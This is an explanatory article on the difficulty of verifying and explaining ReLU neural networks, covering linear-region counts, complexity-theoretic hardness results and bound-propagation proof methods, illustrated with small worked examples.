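# Why the outputs of deep neural networks are hard to validate and explain, and the mathematical methods used to check them

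## What a deep network computes, and what it means to check or explain its output

A deep neural network, or deep network, is a function built from many layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them and passes each sum through a simple non-linear step. An image classifier, for example, takes the colour values of the pixels and gives one score per class, and the class with the highest score is its decision. A training program, rather than an engineer, sets the weights. Engineers collect examples with known answers and choose a measure of error, and the program adjusts the weights a little at a time until the error on the examples is small. Networks trained this way read medical scans, recognise obstacles for vehicles and generate text, often better than any hand-written program.

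Deep neural networks are hard to validate and hard to explain. A hospital or an aviation authority can test a network on examples to decide whether to rely on it, but examples cover almost none of the inputs that the network accepts. Anyone who asks why the network gave a particular output gets, at best, a very long calculation. Researchers have responded with several kinds of evidence, from mathematical proofs about single networks to experiments with doctors. How useful each kind is depends on what a network computes, which is easiest to see in a very small network.

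### A network with two ReLUs

The usual non-linear step in this field is the ReLU (short for "rectified linear unit"), ReLU(z) = max(0, z). It passes positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Take two inputs, x1 and x2, both between −1 and 1, and two ReLUs:

y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2)

*When to Trust AI* (Kwiatkowska and Zhang, 2023), a survey of methods for certifying networks, uses the same first layer in its worked examples. Each ReLU is on or off depending on the sign of its sum, which leaves four cases.

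| x1 + x2 | x1 − x2 | Output y | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | 2·x1 | (0.5, 0.2) gives 1.0 |
| positive | negative | x1 + x2 | (0.2, 0.5) gives 0.7 |
| negative | positive | x1 − x2 | (0.2, −0.5) gives 0.7 |
| negative | negative | 0 | (−0.5, 0.2) gives 0 |

On a drawing of the input square, the two diagonals cut it into four triangles, one per row of the table. Within a triangle the network is a plain linear formula, and neighbouring formulas agree along the shared edge, so the output never jumps. A set of inputs on which the same ReLUs are on is a linear region. (Usage varies. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, call such a set an activation region and keep "linear region" for a connected area where the formula stays the same. They prove that for typical weights the two counts are very similar.)

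The table makes both checking and explaining easy. We can prove that y never exceeds 2 because none of the four formulas can exceed 2 while both inputs stay between −1 and 1. We can explain the output 1.0 at (0.5, 0.2) by saying that y is twice x1 there, and that x2 makes no difference as long as its size stays below x1, even though x2 enters both sums with a non-zero weight. At (0.2, 0.5), however, x2 counts exactly as much as x1. So even in this simple case, how much x2 matters depends on the input.

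The problem is that the table grows quickly. In a network with one layer of ReLUs, each ReLU makes one flat cut through the space of inputs. With d inputs, n ReLUs divide that space into at most C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, d) pieces, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things out of n. *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks* (Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues, 2014) takes this formula from a classical theorem on cutting up space. Two ReLUs and two inputs give at most 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 pieces, while sixteen ReLUs and five inputs give up to 6,885.

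Adding layers can multiply the number of regions, because a later layer repeats its cuts in every place that an earlier layer has mapped to the same values. Montúfar and colleagues describe this as folding. Suppose a layer of two ReLUs folds the interval from 0 to 1 at its middle, so that 0.3 and 0.7 both become 0.6. The next layer then treats both inputs the same way. Ten such layers, 20 ReLUs in all, cut the interval into 2^10 = 1,024 regions, while 20 ReLUs in a single layer can make at most 21. For d inputs and h layers of at most n ReLUs each, the number of regions grows no faster than n^(h·d). This bound is polynomial in the width when the depth and number of inputs are fixed, but exponential in the depth and in the number of inputs. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2026) uses it to explain why listing the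 regions soon becomes impractical.

Those are upper bounds, and trained networks have far fewer regions. In *Characterizing the Discrete Geometry of ReLU Networks*, Gaines and Bi (2026) trained small networks on artificial data and counted every region. They started from one region and solved a small optimisation problem per ReLU to find its neighbours, then continued from those. Networks with five inputs and four layers of 16 ReLUs had about 5 million regions on average. The crudest upper bound, one region for every on/off pattern of the 64 ReLUs, is 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19. Hanin and Rolnick had already argued that a network with d inputs, N ReLUs and random starting weights has on average at most about N^d/d! regions, whatever its depth, and training changed the number little in their experiments. For 64 ReLUs and five inputs, the formula gives 8.9 million, which is close to Gaines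 and Bi's count.

This is only a limited help, because the number of inputs is still in the exponent. On a housing-price network with 8 inputs and 128 ReLUs, Gaines and Bi stopped after 8 million regions, while Hanin and Rolnick's formula allows about 1.8 × 10^12. A network that takes a small colour image has 3,072 inputs. The count may overstate the difficulty somewhat. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) reports from earlier work on trained networks that many regions have nearly the same formula as their neighbours. But a case-by-case proof, like the one for y ≤ 2, still has to check every region.

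### Why nobody can test every input

If the two-ReLU network's two inputs were 8-bit numbers, 256 × 256 = 65,536 tests would cover every possible input. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values, each with 256 levels, so there are 256^3072 possible images, or about 10^7398. A computer running a billion tests a second since the Big Bang would have finished about 4 × 10^26 of them.

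Nearly all of those images are coloured noise, for which nobody needs a right answer, but excluding them requires someone to define which images are not noise. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) uses the term "data manifold" for the inputs that a network will actually receive, and calls the idea crucial to most attempts to define correctness. It also lists the lack of a link to datasets as a defect of the standard language for writing properties down. Even when every image is meaningful, there are too many to check one by one. If each value in a single photograph can change by at most 2 steps out of 256, which is too little for most people to notice, then each value has 5 options (fewer at the very ends of the scale). That gives 5^3072 variants, about 10^2147, all of them pictures of the same thing.

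Even a single-pixel change can alter a network's output. Kwiatkowska and Zhang show a dashboard-camera image of a red traffic light that the network classifies as green after one pixel is turned green. Restricting the changes to a few pixels still leaves too many to test. A fast computer could try all of the roughly 1.7 × 10^10 single-pixel changes to a 32 by 32 image, but there are about 1.5 × 10^20 two-pixel changes, which would take about 4,700 years to test at a billion a second.

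Rather than try every input, testers of ordinary software read the code, pick inputs that send the program down its different branches, and measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests have run. This measure is nearly useless for a neural network. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer (2025) point out in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so one test can reach 100 per cent coverage.

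### Checking against a design, or against a specification

Ordinary software also comes with a design. *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks* (Aravantinos and Diehl, 2018) describes the design process under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software. Engineers break each requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can write code from them without further information, and a comment above each function gives the number of the requirement it serves. A function with no number may be unnecessary or add unwanted behaviour, while a requirement whose number appears above no function suggests that somebody forgot to implement it.

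No one can write such a comment above a weight in a trained network. Aravantinos and Diehl think this is because people turn to networks for problems they have failed to split into parts that they could program by hand, as in decades of work on computer vision. They propose that engineers instead trace the training data, the architecture and the settings of the training run. An inspector can then learn where the weights came from, but not what any of them is for.

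Often there is also no exact requirement to check the output against. A biopsy may settle whether an image shows a tumour, but nobody can write the answer as a condition on pixel values. *Verification of Neural Networks (Lecture Notes)* (2026) argues that if we could state exactly what correctness means, we would probably not need the network.

This is why it helps to distinguish validation from verification. Validation means showing that a network's outputs are fit for their intended use. NIST, the US standards institute, uses the ISO 9000 definition, which requires objective evidence about "a specific intended use or application". An example is comparing a tumour classifier's answers with biopsy results in patients like those it will be used for. Verification means showing that a network meets a written specification, which states exactly which outputs are allowed for which inputs. *Mining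 Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification* (2026) writes a specification as a pair of conditions, one on the input and one on the output. For example, "If x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1, then y is at most 2" is a specification. The four-case argument verifies that the network meets it, but showing that this bound is useful for a particular application would require validation.

Researchers have studied local robustness more than any other specification. A network is locally robust at an input if no change within a set limit alters its decision. Suppose the two-ReLU network decides "yes" when y is above 0.5. At (0.5, 0.2), y is 1.0, so the decision is yes. If each input may move by up to 0.1, x1 is at least 0.4 and x2 is at most 0.3. The formula 2·x1 therefore still holds, and y is at least 0.8, so the network is locally robust there for changes of that size. If each input may move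 by up to 0.3, the input can become (0.2, 0.2), where y is 0.4 and the decision is no. If yes is the right answer for both points, (0.2, 0.2) is an adversarial example, which is an input changed slightly, on purpose, so that the decision becomes wrong.

Local robustness is popular partly because it needs no definition of a tumour, only the assumption that a tiny change to the picture does not turn a tumour into healthy tissue. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025), which presents a tool for writing and checking a wider range of properties, criticizes research for largely keeping to this narrow class. The criticism is reasonable, because a classifier that labels every scan "no tumour" is perfectly robust but useless.

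A checking tool is sound if it never reports a false property as proved. A tool that reported "y stays below 1.999" as proved after trying 1,000 random inputs on the two-ReLU network would be unsound. The claim is false, but 1,000 random inputs would miss every counterexample nearly 80% of the time. A tool is complete if, given enough time, it can prove or disprove every property of the kind it accepts. A tool that bounds each ReLU separately is sound but not complete. It finds that each ReLU can reach 2 and concludes that y is at most 4, so it has to return "unknown" for the property y ≤ 2. Checking the four regions one by one settles the question.

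Distribution shift is a difference between the data used to test a network and the data it receives in use, such as scans from a new make of scanner. Proofs do not remove this problem, because each proof covers only a specified set of inputs. For example, the bound y ≤ 2 covers inputs between −1 and 1, but if a faulty sensor delivers (3, 0), y is 6.

### Secrecy, expertise and scale

Opacity here means that people who can see a network's weights still cannot say why it gave an output. Explaining an output is hard even though a computer can print the exact formula that holds around any given image. For a 32 by 32 color image, that formula has 3,072 coefficients for every class score, and no doctor would accept it as a reason for a diagnosis. Shorter explanations exist, such as attributions, which give each input feature one number for its share in the output, but researchers have to test whether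 they accurately describe the network.

"Opacity" also has a wider meaning, which causes confusion in debates about disclosure. Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, separated three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, because companies and governments don't disclose their algorithms. The second is that most people lack the training to read code. The third is that machine learning adjusts very many quantities at once, in calculations that do not match the scale and style of human reasoning, so even experts with full access cannot follow them. Publishing a network's weights removes the secrecy about the network itself, although the training data may stay private. It also lets lay readers hire an expert, but it does not give them expertise themselves or reduce the mismatch with human reasoning.

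Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its elements that matter for knowledge. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Humphreys was writing about scientific simulations, whose computations are so fast and complex that no person or group can in practice reproduce or understand them. A deep network's computation can also be too long to reproduce by hand. If a classifier makes four billion multiplications per image, a person who did one every ten seconds without sleeping would need about 1,270 years to complete those for a single image.

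Length alone does not make a computation opaque, though. Nobody could follow by hand a program that sorts a billion numbers, yet people know why its output is in order, because they understand the method and can prove that it works. Beisbart, also a philosopher of science, later proposed a definition that handles this case better, under which a method is opaque to the degree that humans find it difficult to know and to understand why its outcomes arise. San Pedro also argues, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, that opacity comes in degrees. On such a view, a large image classifier is both long and opaque, the two-ReLU network is neither, and the sorting program is long but hardly opaque.

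Humphreys writes that if mathematicians found exact solutions to equations that scientists can now handle only by computer, the opacity between the model and its application would disappear, because nobody would have to follow the computer's run. A proof about a network offers something similar for a single property. The argument for y ≤ 2 covers every input in the square, so nobody has to trace the calculation for each one. Publishing the weights matters for such proofs because a tool that analyzes the sums inside a network needs the numbers in them.

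## Theorems on the cost of checking and explaining a network

The proof that y never exceeds 2 in the two-ReLU network went through four cases, and a larger network can have billions. A cleverer method might not need to go through them all. For example, adding the numbers from 1 to 1,000 one by one takes 999 steps, but the formula 1,000 × 1,001 / 2 gives the same answer with one multiplication and one division. Theorems from complexity theory, the branch of computer science that studies how many steps a problem requires, imply that no such shortcut works for every ReLU network unless one also exists for thousands of other problems, for which people have searched for shortcuts without success for decades. Finding the shortest explanation of an output is probably even harder.

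### NP-hardness

The standard hard problem is 3-SAT. It consists of variables that can each be true or false, and a list of clauses such as (a or not-b or c), each of which joins three variables or their negations with "or". The question is whether some assignment of true and false makes every clause true. Checking a proposed assignment is quick, but finding one may not be, since 100 variables have 2^100 possible assignments, or about 10^30.

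Computer scientists usually count a method as fast if it runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as the square or cube. The class NP contains the yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a proof that a fast method can check. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and 3-SAT is NP-hard. Nobody has found a fast method for 3-SAT, and most researchers believe that none exists (the conjecture P ≠ NP). Researchers can prove that another problem is NP-hard by finding a fast method that translates every 3-SAT formula into a case of that problem with the same answer.

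### From a formula to a network

Take the formula (a or not-b or c) and (not-a or b or c) and (not-a or not-b or not-c). Let a, b and c be network inputs between 0 and 1, where 1 means true and 0 means false, so that 1 − b stands for not-b. The first clause becomes

1 − ReLU(1 − a − (1 − b) − c)

If at least one of the three parts is true, the sum inside the ReLU is zero or negative, so the ReLU outputs 0 and the clause scores 1. If all three are false, the ReLU outputs 1 and the clause scores 0. The total score is then the number of satisfied clauses.

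The difficulty is that the inputs can also take values in between. If every input is 0.5, the three parts of each clause add up to 1.5, so every clause scores 1, even in a formula that no true-or-false assignment satisfies. The network therefore needs a penalty for each input x:

x − ReLU(2x − 1)

This rises from 0 at x = 0 to 0.5 at x = 0.5 and falls back to 0 at x = 1. The output y is the total score minus the three penalties.

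| a, b, c | Clause scores | Penalties | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1 + 1 + 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0 + 1 + 1 | 0 | 2 |
| 0.9, 1, 0 | 0.9 + 1 + 1 | 0.1 | 2.8 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 + 1 + 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

No clause scores more than 1 and no penalty is negative, so y reaches 3 only if every input is 0 or 1 and every clause holds. For a formula with m clauses, the specification "if all inputs lie between 0 and 1, then y is below m" is true exactly when no assignment satisfies the formula. A verifier that was fast on all ReLU networks would therefore solve 3-SAT. (Strictly, the NP-hard question is whether an input exists that violates the specification, and theorists call the opposite question coNP-hard. A tool that answers one also answers the other.)

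*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced an early proof tool for ReLU networks, stated that the problem is NP-complete, meaning NP-hard and itself in NP. The result was right, but the proof had gaps, which *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) identified and repaired. One gap was in the part that rules out values between 0 and 1. Katz and colleagues required the output of ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1), for a small ε, to lie between 0 and ε, believing this would force x close to 0 or 1. But with ε = 0.1 and x = 0.5, both terms are 0, so the output is 0, which is within the allowed range. Since inputs of 0.5 satisfy every clause, the translation would have made every formula appear satisfiable. Katz and colleagues fixed this in a later version. Sälzer and Lange instead used the penalty above with its sign reversed.

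The other gap was in the proof that the problem belongs to NP. Katz and colleagues proposed that the quickly checkable proof be an input that violates the specification, but they did not show that such an input can always be written in a reasonable number of digits. Sälzer and Lange instead use a list of which ReLUs are on. Once that list is fixed, the network is a linear formula, and linear programming, a standard fast method for linear constraints, can find a violating input that matches the list or show that none exists. It also follows that verification takes polynomial time if the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit.

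Other restrictions do not help much. Sälzer and Lange prove hardness even for networks with one layer of ReLUs and one output, like the one above. They also prove it for networks whose weights and constants take only three values: zero, one negative number and one positive number. Rounding a network's weights coarsely to save memory therefore does not remove the worst case.

### Networks with few inputs or few layers

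The 3-SAT network needs one input per variable, so it leaves open whether networks with few inputs are easy to verify. Suppose a network has d inputs and takes N symbols to write down. A running time of 2^d · N would be manageable for small d, but N^d would not. For N = 1,000 and d = 5, the first is 32,000 steps and the second is 10^15. Froese and colleagues prove that verification is W[1]-hard in the number of inputs, even with one layer of ReLUs. This means no algorithm can have a running time like the first, in which d affects only a factor in front of a fixed power of N, unless the widely believed conjecture FPT ≠ W[1] is false. That conjecture plays a role similar to P ≠ NP.

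Their proof starts from a graph whose nodes have k colours. The problem is to choose one node of each colour so that all the chosen nodes are connected to each other. Froese and colleagues number the nodes 1, 2, 4, 8, 13 and so on, a sequence in which no two pairs have the same sum. They then build a network with one input per colour. Each input adds up to 1 to the output if it is close to the number of a node of its colour, and each pair of inputs adds up to 1 more if their sum is close to the sum of two connected nodes' numbers. With three colours, the maximum output is 6 if three suitable nodes exist and at most 5 otherwise. The network then has only three inputs, however large the graph is.

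If the number of layers can also grow, the problem is NP-hard even with a single input, because one number can encode many choices in its digits. For example, 407 can encode the choices 4, 0 and 7. The early layers extract the digits one at a time, and the later layers evaluate a formula on them.

Bounding each ReLU of the two-ReLU network separately gave an upper bound of 4 on the output, twice the true maximum. Froese and colleagues prove that even approximating the maximum output to within any fixed factor is NP-hard, so if P ≠ NP, every fast method for bounding outputs will be far off on some networks.

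### The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Listing all linear regions and solving a linear program in each takes about n^(h·d) steps for h layers of n ReLUs. Froese and colleagues also showed that this is essentially the best possible if the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) holds. ETH was the conjecture that 3-SAT with m variables takes at least 2^(δm) steps for some fixed δ > 0, which is stronger than P ≠ NP. The latest version of their paper is dated 3 September 2026, before OpenAI and Anthropic refuted ETH in October.

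*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) explains one of OpenAI's algorithms with a small example. Five of the eight possible assignments to a, b and c satisfy both (a or b) and (b or c). Because both clauses contain b, we can't count their solutions separately. The algorithm therefore replaces b in the second clause with a mixture, (1 − T)·b + T·c, and treats the count as a function of T, which here is 5 − 2T. At T = 1 the second clause contains only c, so the problem splits into two independent parts, with 3 × 1 = 3 solutions. The algorithm uses this value and the slope there, −2, to calculate the true count of 5 at T = 0. For large formulas it must balance the size of the parts against the computation needed for the slopes, and the total computation is slightly less than exponential in the number of variables.

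The refutation of ETH does not affect the NP-hardness result, because the translation from 3-SAT is still correct and P ≠ NP is still open. The W[1]-hardness result also stands. The conjecture that makes it significant has lost one argument in its favour, since ETH implied it, but it has not been disproved. The claim that listing regions is essentially optimal has lost its support, so a faster method for networks with few inputs can no longer be ruled out on those grounds, though the refutation does not provide one.

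Some of the lost bounds can be recovered from an older and weaker conjecture, the Satisfiability Hypothesis (SH), which Stearns and Hunt proposed in 1990. Under SH, no algorithm solves satisfiability problems of length L in 2^(L^c) steps for any constant c below 1. The new algorithms are too slow to contradict this. In *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026) prove that SH gives almost the same lower bounds as ETH for any problem into which 3-SAT can be translated without much growth in size.

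Brunner and colleagues restate bounds for many problems on graphs and formulas, but for no network problem. But their general theorem applies to the network built above, which needs one ReLU per clause and two per variable (the second passes x on to the output). So if SH holds, no method can verify every network with R ReLUs in about 2^(R^0.99) steps. In that case, trying all 2^R on/off patterns is not far from the best possible in the worst case. The claim about networks with few inputs is a type of bound they don't restate, in which the number of inputs is the exponent of the network's size.

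The new algorithms do not make today's verifiers faster. Those verifiers never depended on ETH, and they could use the algorithms only by translating a network into a satisfiability problem, which still would not save time in practice. Dias and Lima traced the constants in OpenAI's proof for formulas with at most a few clauses per variable. They found that the guaranteed running time is shorter than that of trying every assignment only when the number of variables and clauses, written in binary, has more than a billion digits, which makes the formula too large to store.

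### Networks that run repeatedly, and faulty weights

A vehicle's controller runs many times, and each output affects the next input. Bournez, Cohen and Wurm (2026), in *Iterated Narrow Networks*, study a simple version of this, in which a network with only four ReLUs per layer maps four numbers to four numbers and then receives its own output as input. They ask whether the network can ever reach a given set of states from a given set of starting states.

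The answer depends on how the user limits the number of runs. If computing time is measured against the limit itself, the problem is NP-complete. If it is measured against the number of digits in the limit, so that a million runs count as seven digits, the problem is NEXP-complete. NEXP-complete problems provably have no polynomial-time method, whether or not P equals NP. With no limit, the problem is undecidable, so no program can answer it correctly for every network. The proof builds a network that simulates an arbitrary computer program, storing the program's memory in the digits of the network's inputs, and no general method can decide whether a program will ever reach a given state. Bournez and colleagues also cite a related result about the capability of transformers, the networks behind language models, rather than the difficulty of verifying them. Merrill and Sabharwal showed in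 2024 that transformers can solve harder problems as they write out more intermediate steps.

The weights themselves may also be uncertain, for example because radiation can flip bits in an aircraft's memory. *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that verification is hard even without ReLUs if each weight may lie anywhere in a small range. In an ordinary specification, only the inputs vary, and the network multiplies them by known constants. If the weights vary too, the network multiplies unknowns by each other from layer to layer, so linear programming no longer applies.

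### Sufficient and contrastive reasons

Many questions about explanations are verification questions. A sufficient reason is a set of input features that, when held fixed, keeps the decision the same whatever the other features are. Suppose again that the two-ReLU network decides "yes" when y is above 0.5. At the input (1, 0.2), y is 2. It stays at 2 for any x2 as long as x1 is 1, so x1 alone is a sufficient reason for the decision. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan, Huang and Katz (2026) distinguish a sufficient reason from a contrastive reason, which is a set of features that can be changed to change the decision. Here x2 is not a contrastive reason, but x1 is, because changing it to −1 gives y = 0.

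At (0.2, 0.9) the decision is again yes, with y = 1.1, but neither feature alone is sufficient. If x2 moves to 0, y falls to 0.4, and if x1 moves to −1, y falls to 0. The only sufficient reason contains both features, which is uninformative because all the input features together are always a sufficient reason. Researchers therefore look for small sufficient reasons.

Checking whether a set of features is sufficient takes one verification query, which fixes those features, lets the others vary and tests whether the decision can change. A simple way to find a sufficient set is to start with all the features fixed and try to release them one at a time, keeping a feature fixed only if releasing it could change the decision. With 3,072 features this takes 3,072 queries. No feature in the resulting set can be dropped, but the set may not be the smallest. Suppose a network outputs yes if A is true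 or if B and C are both true, and all three are true for the input being explained. The method ends with B and C if it tries to release A first, but with A alone if it starts with B.

Finding the smallest sufficient reason is harder than verification because it involves determining whether there exists a small set of features such that the decision stays the same for all values of the others, while verification has only the "for all" part. Questions that combine "exists" and "for all" in this way belong to a class called Σ2p, which contains NP and which most theorists believe is larger. Barceló and colleagues proved in 2020 that finding the smallest sufficient reason is Σ2p-hard for neural networks.

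Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) explain in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* that, under standard assumptions, the task requires exponentially many verification queries in the worst case. It would therefore remain slow even if a verifier answered each query instantly. A naive search is slow because there are about 2 × 10^28 ways to choose ten features out of 3,072, and learning that one choice is insufficient rules out only that set and its subsets. The security problem of detecting a hidden trigger has the same two-layer structure. A hidden trigger is a pattern that makes the network give an attacker's chosen output on every input that contains it. Wurm shows that detecting one is Σ2p-complete if the trigger's values come from a fixed list.

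These results also allow a comparison with models that people usually consider easier to understand. The table combines the 2020 results for networks with those from *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025), which covers groups of models that vote on the answer.

| Task | One decision tree | One linear model | Many trees or linear models voting | ReLU network |
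|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check one sufficient reason | polynomial | polynomial | coNP-complete | a verification query |
| Find the smallest contrastive reason | polynomial | polynomial | NP-complete | NP-hard |
| Find the smallest sufficient reason | NP-complete | polynomial | Σ2p-complete | Σ2p-hard |

Two linear models are enough to make explanation hard, but a small, fixed number of decision trees is not. The table's entry for one decision tree shows that hardness in this sense is different from opacity. Finding the smallest sufficient reason for a tree's output is NP-hard, yet a person can follow the tree's questions from top to bottom, and the features on that path are a sufficient reason. Hardness here measures how much computation it takes to find a particular kind of short explanation with a guarantee.

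### Easier models and easier questions

One way to reduce the computation is to restrict the network. In a neural additive model, a separate small network processes each feature, and the model adds the results. The features do not interact, so each has its own worst-case effect on the total. Suppose the score is 5 points above the threshold, and releasing features A, B and C could lower it by at most 1, 2 and 4 points. Releasing A and B lowers the score by at most 3 points, but releasing all three could lower it by 7, so C alone is the smallest sufficient reason. For such models, the number of verification queries grows only in proportion to the number of features.

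Refaeli and colleagues showed that the problem becomes Σ2p-hard again if parts of the model may depend on several features at once, even when the number of features per part has a fixed limit. In one of their examples, two parts of a model share the feature x2. When x2 is 0 they contribute −2 and 3, and when x2 is 1 they contribute 3 and −2. The total is 1 either way, so releasing x2 is safe. But adding up the worst case of each part gives −4, so this method would wrongly classify releasing x2 as unsafe.

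The proposed remedy is to accept the pessimistic sum and search for the smallest set that passes this stricter test. Any such set is still a sufficient reason, though it may be larger than necessary, and the number of rounds of verification queries grows only linearly. On nine benchmarks, the explanations were smaller than those from existing algorithms, and the models were more accurate than purely additive ones. This seems a sensible trade-off when a designer can choose the model, but it does not help someone who has to explain an existing network.

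A counterfactual explanation describes the smallest change to an input that would have changed the decision, such as the smallest increase in income that would have got a loan approved. *On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews the known results and finds that computing counterfactuals is hard for most models, with exceptions such as decision trees. It also proves that, in several settings, even finding a change whose size is within a fixed factor of the smallest is hard.

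The 3-SAT network shows how this can happen. Suppose it decides "yes" when y reaches m, the number of clauses, and the starting input is 0.5 everywhere, which gives a "no". A change to the input can produce a "yes" only if the formula has a solution. So a method guaranteed to find a change at most 100 times as large as the smallest one would still have to solve 3-SAT. Popular tools find counterfactuals for ordinary networks, but as Artelt and colleagues note, most cannot guarantee that the change they report is the smallest. For example, a tool may report that an applicant needs to earn 5,000 more when 500 would have been enough.

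Bassan and colleagues also explain a network's behaviour across a whole dataset, by looking for a set of features that, when fixed, preserves the decision with a given average probability. Surprisingly, this is easier than explaining a single decision. For example, a network with two binary inputs might output yes unless x1 is 1 and x2 is 0. At the input (1, 1) it outputs yes. If both features take random values, the output is yes with probability 75%, but fixing x1 at 1 lowers this to 50%. Fixing more features can therefore make a single decision less certain, so methods that improve a set step by step can fail. Averaged over all four inputs, however, fixing x1 raises the probability of keeping the original decision from 62.5% to 75%, and Bassan and colleagues prove that this average never falls as more features are fixed. For a fixed dataset, they can find in polynomial time a set from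 which no feature can be dropped, and can also get within a constant factor of the smallest set's size. The drawback is that a patient who asks about one diagnosis gets an explanation of the network's diagnoses in general.

### What worst-case theorems leave open about a trained network

An NP-hardness theorem applies to networks as a class. The hard cases in the proofs have weights derived from a difficult formula, and training may never produce anything like them. The theorems therefore do not tell us how long it takes to check one trained network against one specification. Katz and colleagues made this point when they announced the original result. In their experiments on aircraft collision-avoidance networks, the search could ignore many of the ReLUs, which shrank it by a factor of ten or more. Wurm similarly notes that a Σ2p-complete problem may still have easy instances.

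Wurm cites a result by Soltanalian suggesting that a little noise does not make hard networks easy to verify. If small random errors affect every weight, no sound and complete verifier is fast on average over those errors, under a standard assumption slightly stronger than P ≠ NP. Networks close to a hard one can therefore be hard too. This result also leaves open how hard trained networks are to verify, because training does not simply add random noise to a 3-SAT network.

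The difficulty of checking a network depends more on how many ReLUs can switch on or off within the inputs the specification covers than on the total number of ReLUs. In the earlier robustness example, no ReLU can switch under changes of up to 0.1, but one can under changes of up to 0.3, which makes two cases to check. A network with a million ReLUs could be easy to check around one photograph, if only ten can switch there, and hard around another where many more can.

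The theorems about ReLU networks also assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Alsmann, Lange and Sälzer, whose work Wurm summarises, studied networks that use numbers of limited precision and specifications about individual bits. They found that verification is PSPACE-complete, which most theorists believe is harder than NP-complete. A tool that treats rounded numbers as exact avoids this extra difficulty, but its proof applies to a slightly different network from the one that runs.

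## How a property of a network is proved

A verification tool calculates limits on a network's output that hold for a whole set of inputs. If the limits are too loose to show whether the property holds, the tool splits the set into cases and recalculates them for each case. The two-ReLU network is small enough to do this by hand. Its output is y = ReLU(x1 + x2) + ReLU(x1 − x2), where both inputs lie between −1 and 1, and the true maximum of y is 2.

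### Three upper limits on y

Interval arithmetic, which gave the earlier limit of 4, keeps only the lowest and highest possible values of each quantity. Both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2 lie between −2 and 2, so each ReLU's output lies between 0 and 2, and y lies between 0 and 4.

This limit is too high because y could reach 4 only if both ReLUs output 2 for the same input. ReLU(x1 + x2) is 2 only when x2 = 1, and ReLU(x1 − x2) is 2 only when x2 = −1. The intervals do not record that both sums depend on the same x2.

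A better method keeps the inputs in the formula. Let z be the sum that enters a ReLU. Between z = −2 and z = 2, the graph of ReLU(z) never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends, (−2, 0) and (2, 2). That line is z/2 + 1. Putting it in place of both ReLUs gives

y ≤ (x1 + x2)/2 + 1 + (x1 − x2)/2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3

Now x2 cancels, as it should. The remaining error comes from the line, which is 1 at z = 0, where the ReLU is 0.

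Splitting on whether a ReLU is on or off removes that error. The first split is on ReLU(x1 + x2). If it is off, y = ReLU(x1 − x2), which is at most 2. If it is on, y = x1 + x2 + ReLU(x1 − x2), and the line gives y ≤ 1.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 + 1 ≤ 3. This bound is still too high, so this case needs a second split.

| ReLU(x1 + x2) | ReLU(x1 − x2) | Formula for y | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| off | on or off | ReLU(x1 − x2) | 2 |
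| on | on | 2·x1 | 2 |
| on | off | x1 + x2 | 2 |

Every input belongs to one of these three cases, so y ≤ 2 everywhere. The input (1, 0) gives exactly 2, so no limit below 2 would hold. The network has four linear regions, but the proof needs only three cases because the same limit holds in two of the regions.

### Interval and linear bound propagation

Interval bound propagation applies the first method layer by layer. To find the highest value of a weighted sum, it uses the highest value of each input with a positive weight and the lowest value of each input with a negative weight. It does the opposite for the lowest value, then applies the ReLU to both bounds. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

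The error from interval arithmetic builds up with depth, even without any ReLUs. Suppose x1 and x2 lie between −1 and 1. One layer computes s = x1 + x2 and t = x1 − x2, and the next computes (s + t)/2 and (s − t)/2, which restores x1 and x2. But interval arithmetic gives a range of −2 to 2 for s and t, and the same range for the restored inputs. After ten such pairs of layers, it gives −1,024 to 1,024.

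Linear bound propagation, the method with the lines, avoids this because terms can cancel. CROWN and DeepPoly are its best-known versions. If the sum z that enters a ReLU lies between l and u, there are three possibilities. When l is zero or more, the ReLU is always on and equals z. When u is zero or less, it is always off and equals 0. Otherwise the ReLU is unsettled (most papers say "unstable"), and the method uses two lines:

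α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l)

Here α can be any number from 0 to 1. With l = −2 and u = 2, the upper line is (2/4)·(z + 2) = z/2 + 1, as before.

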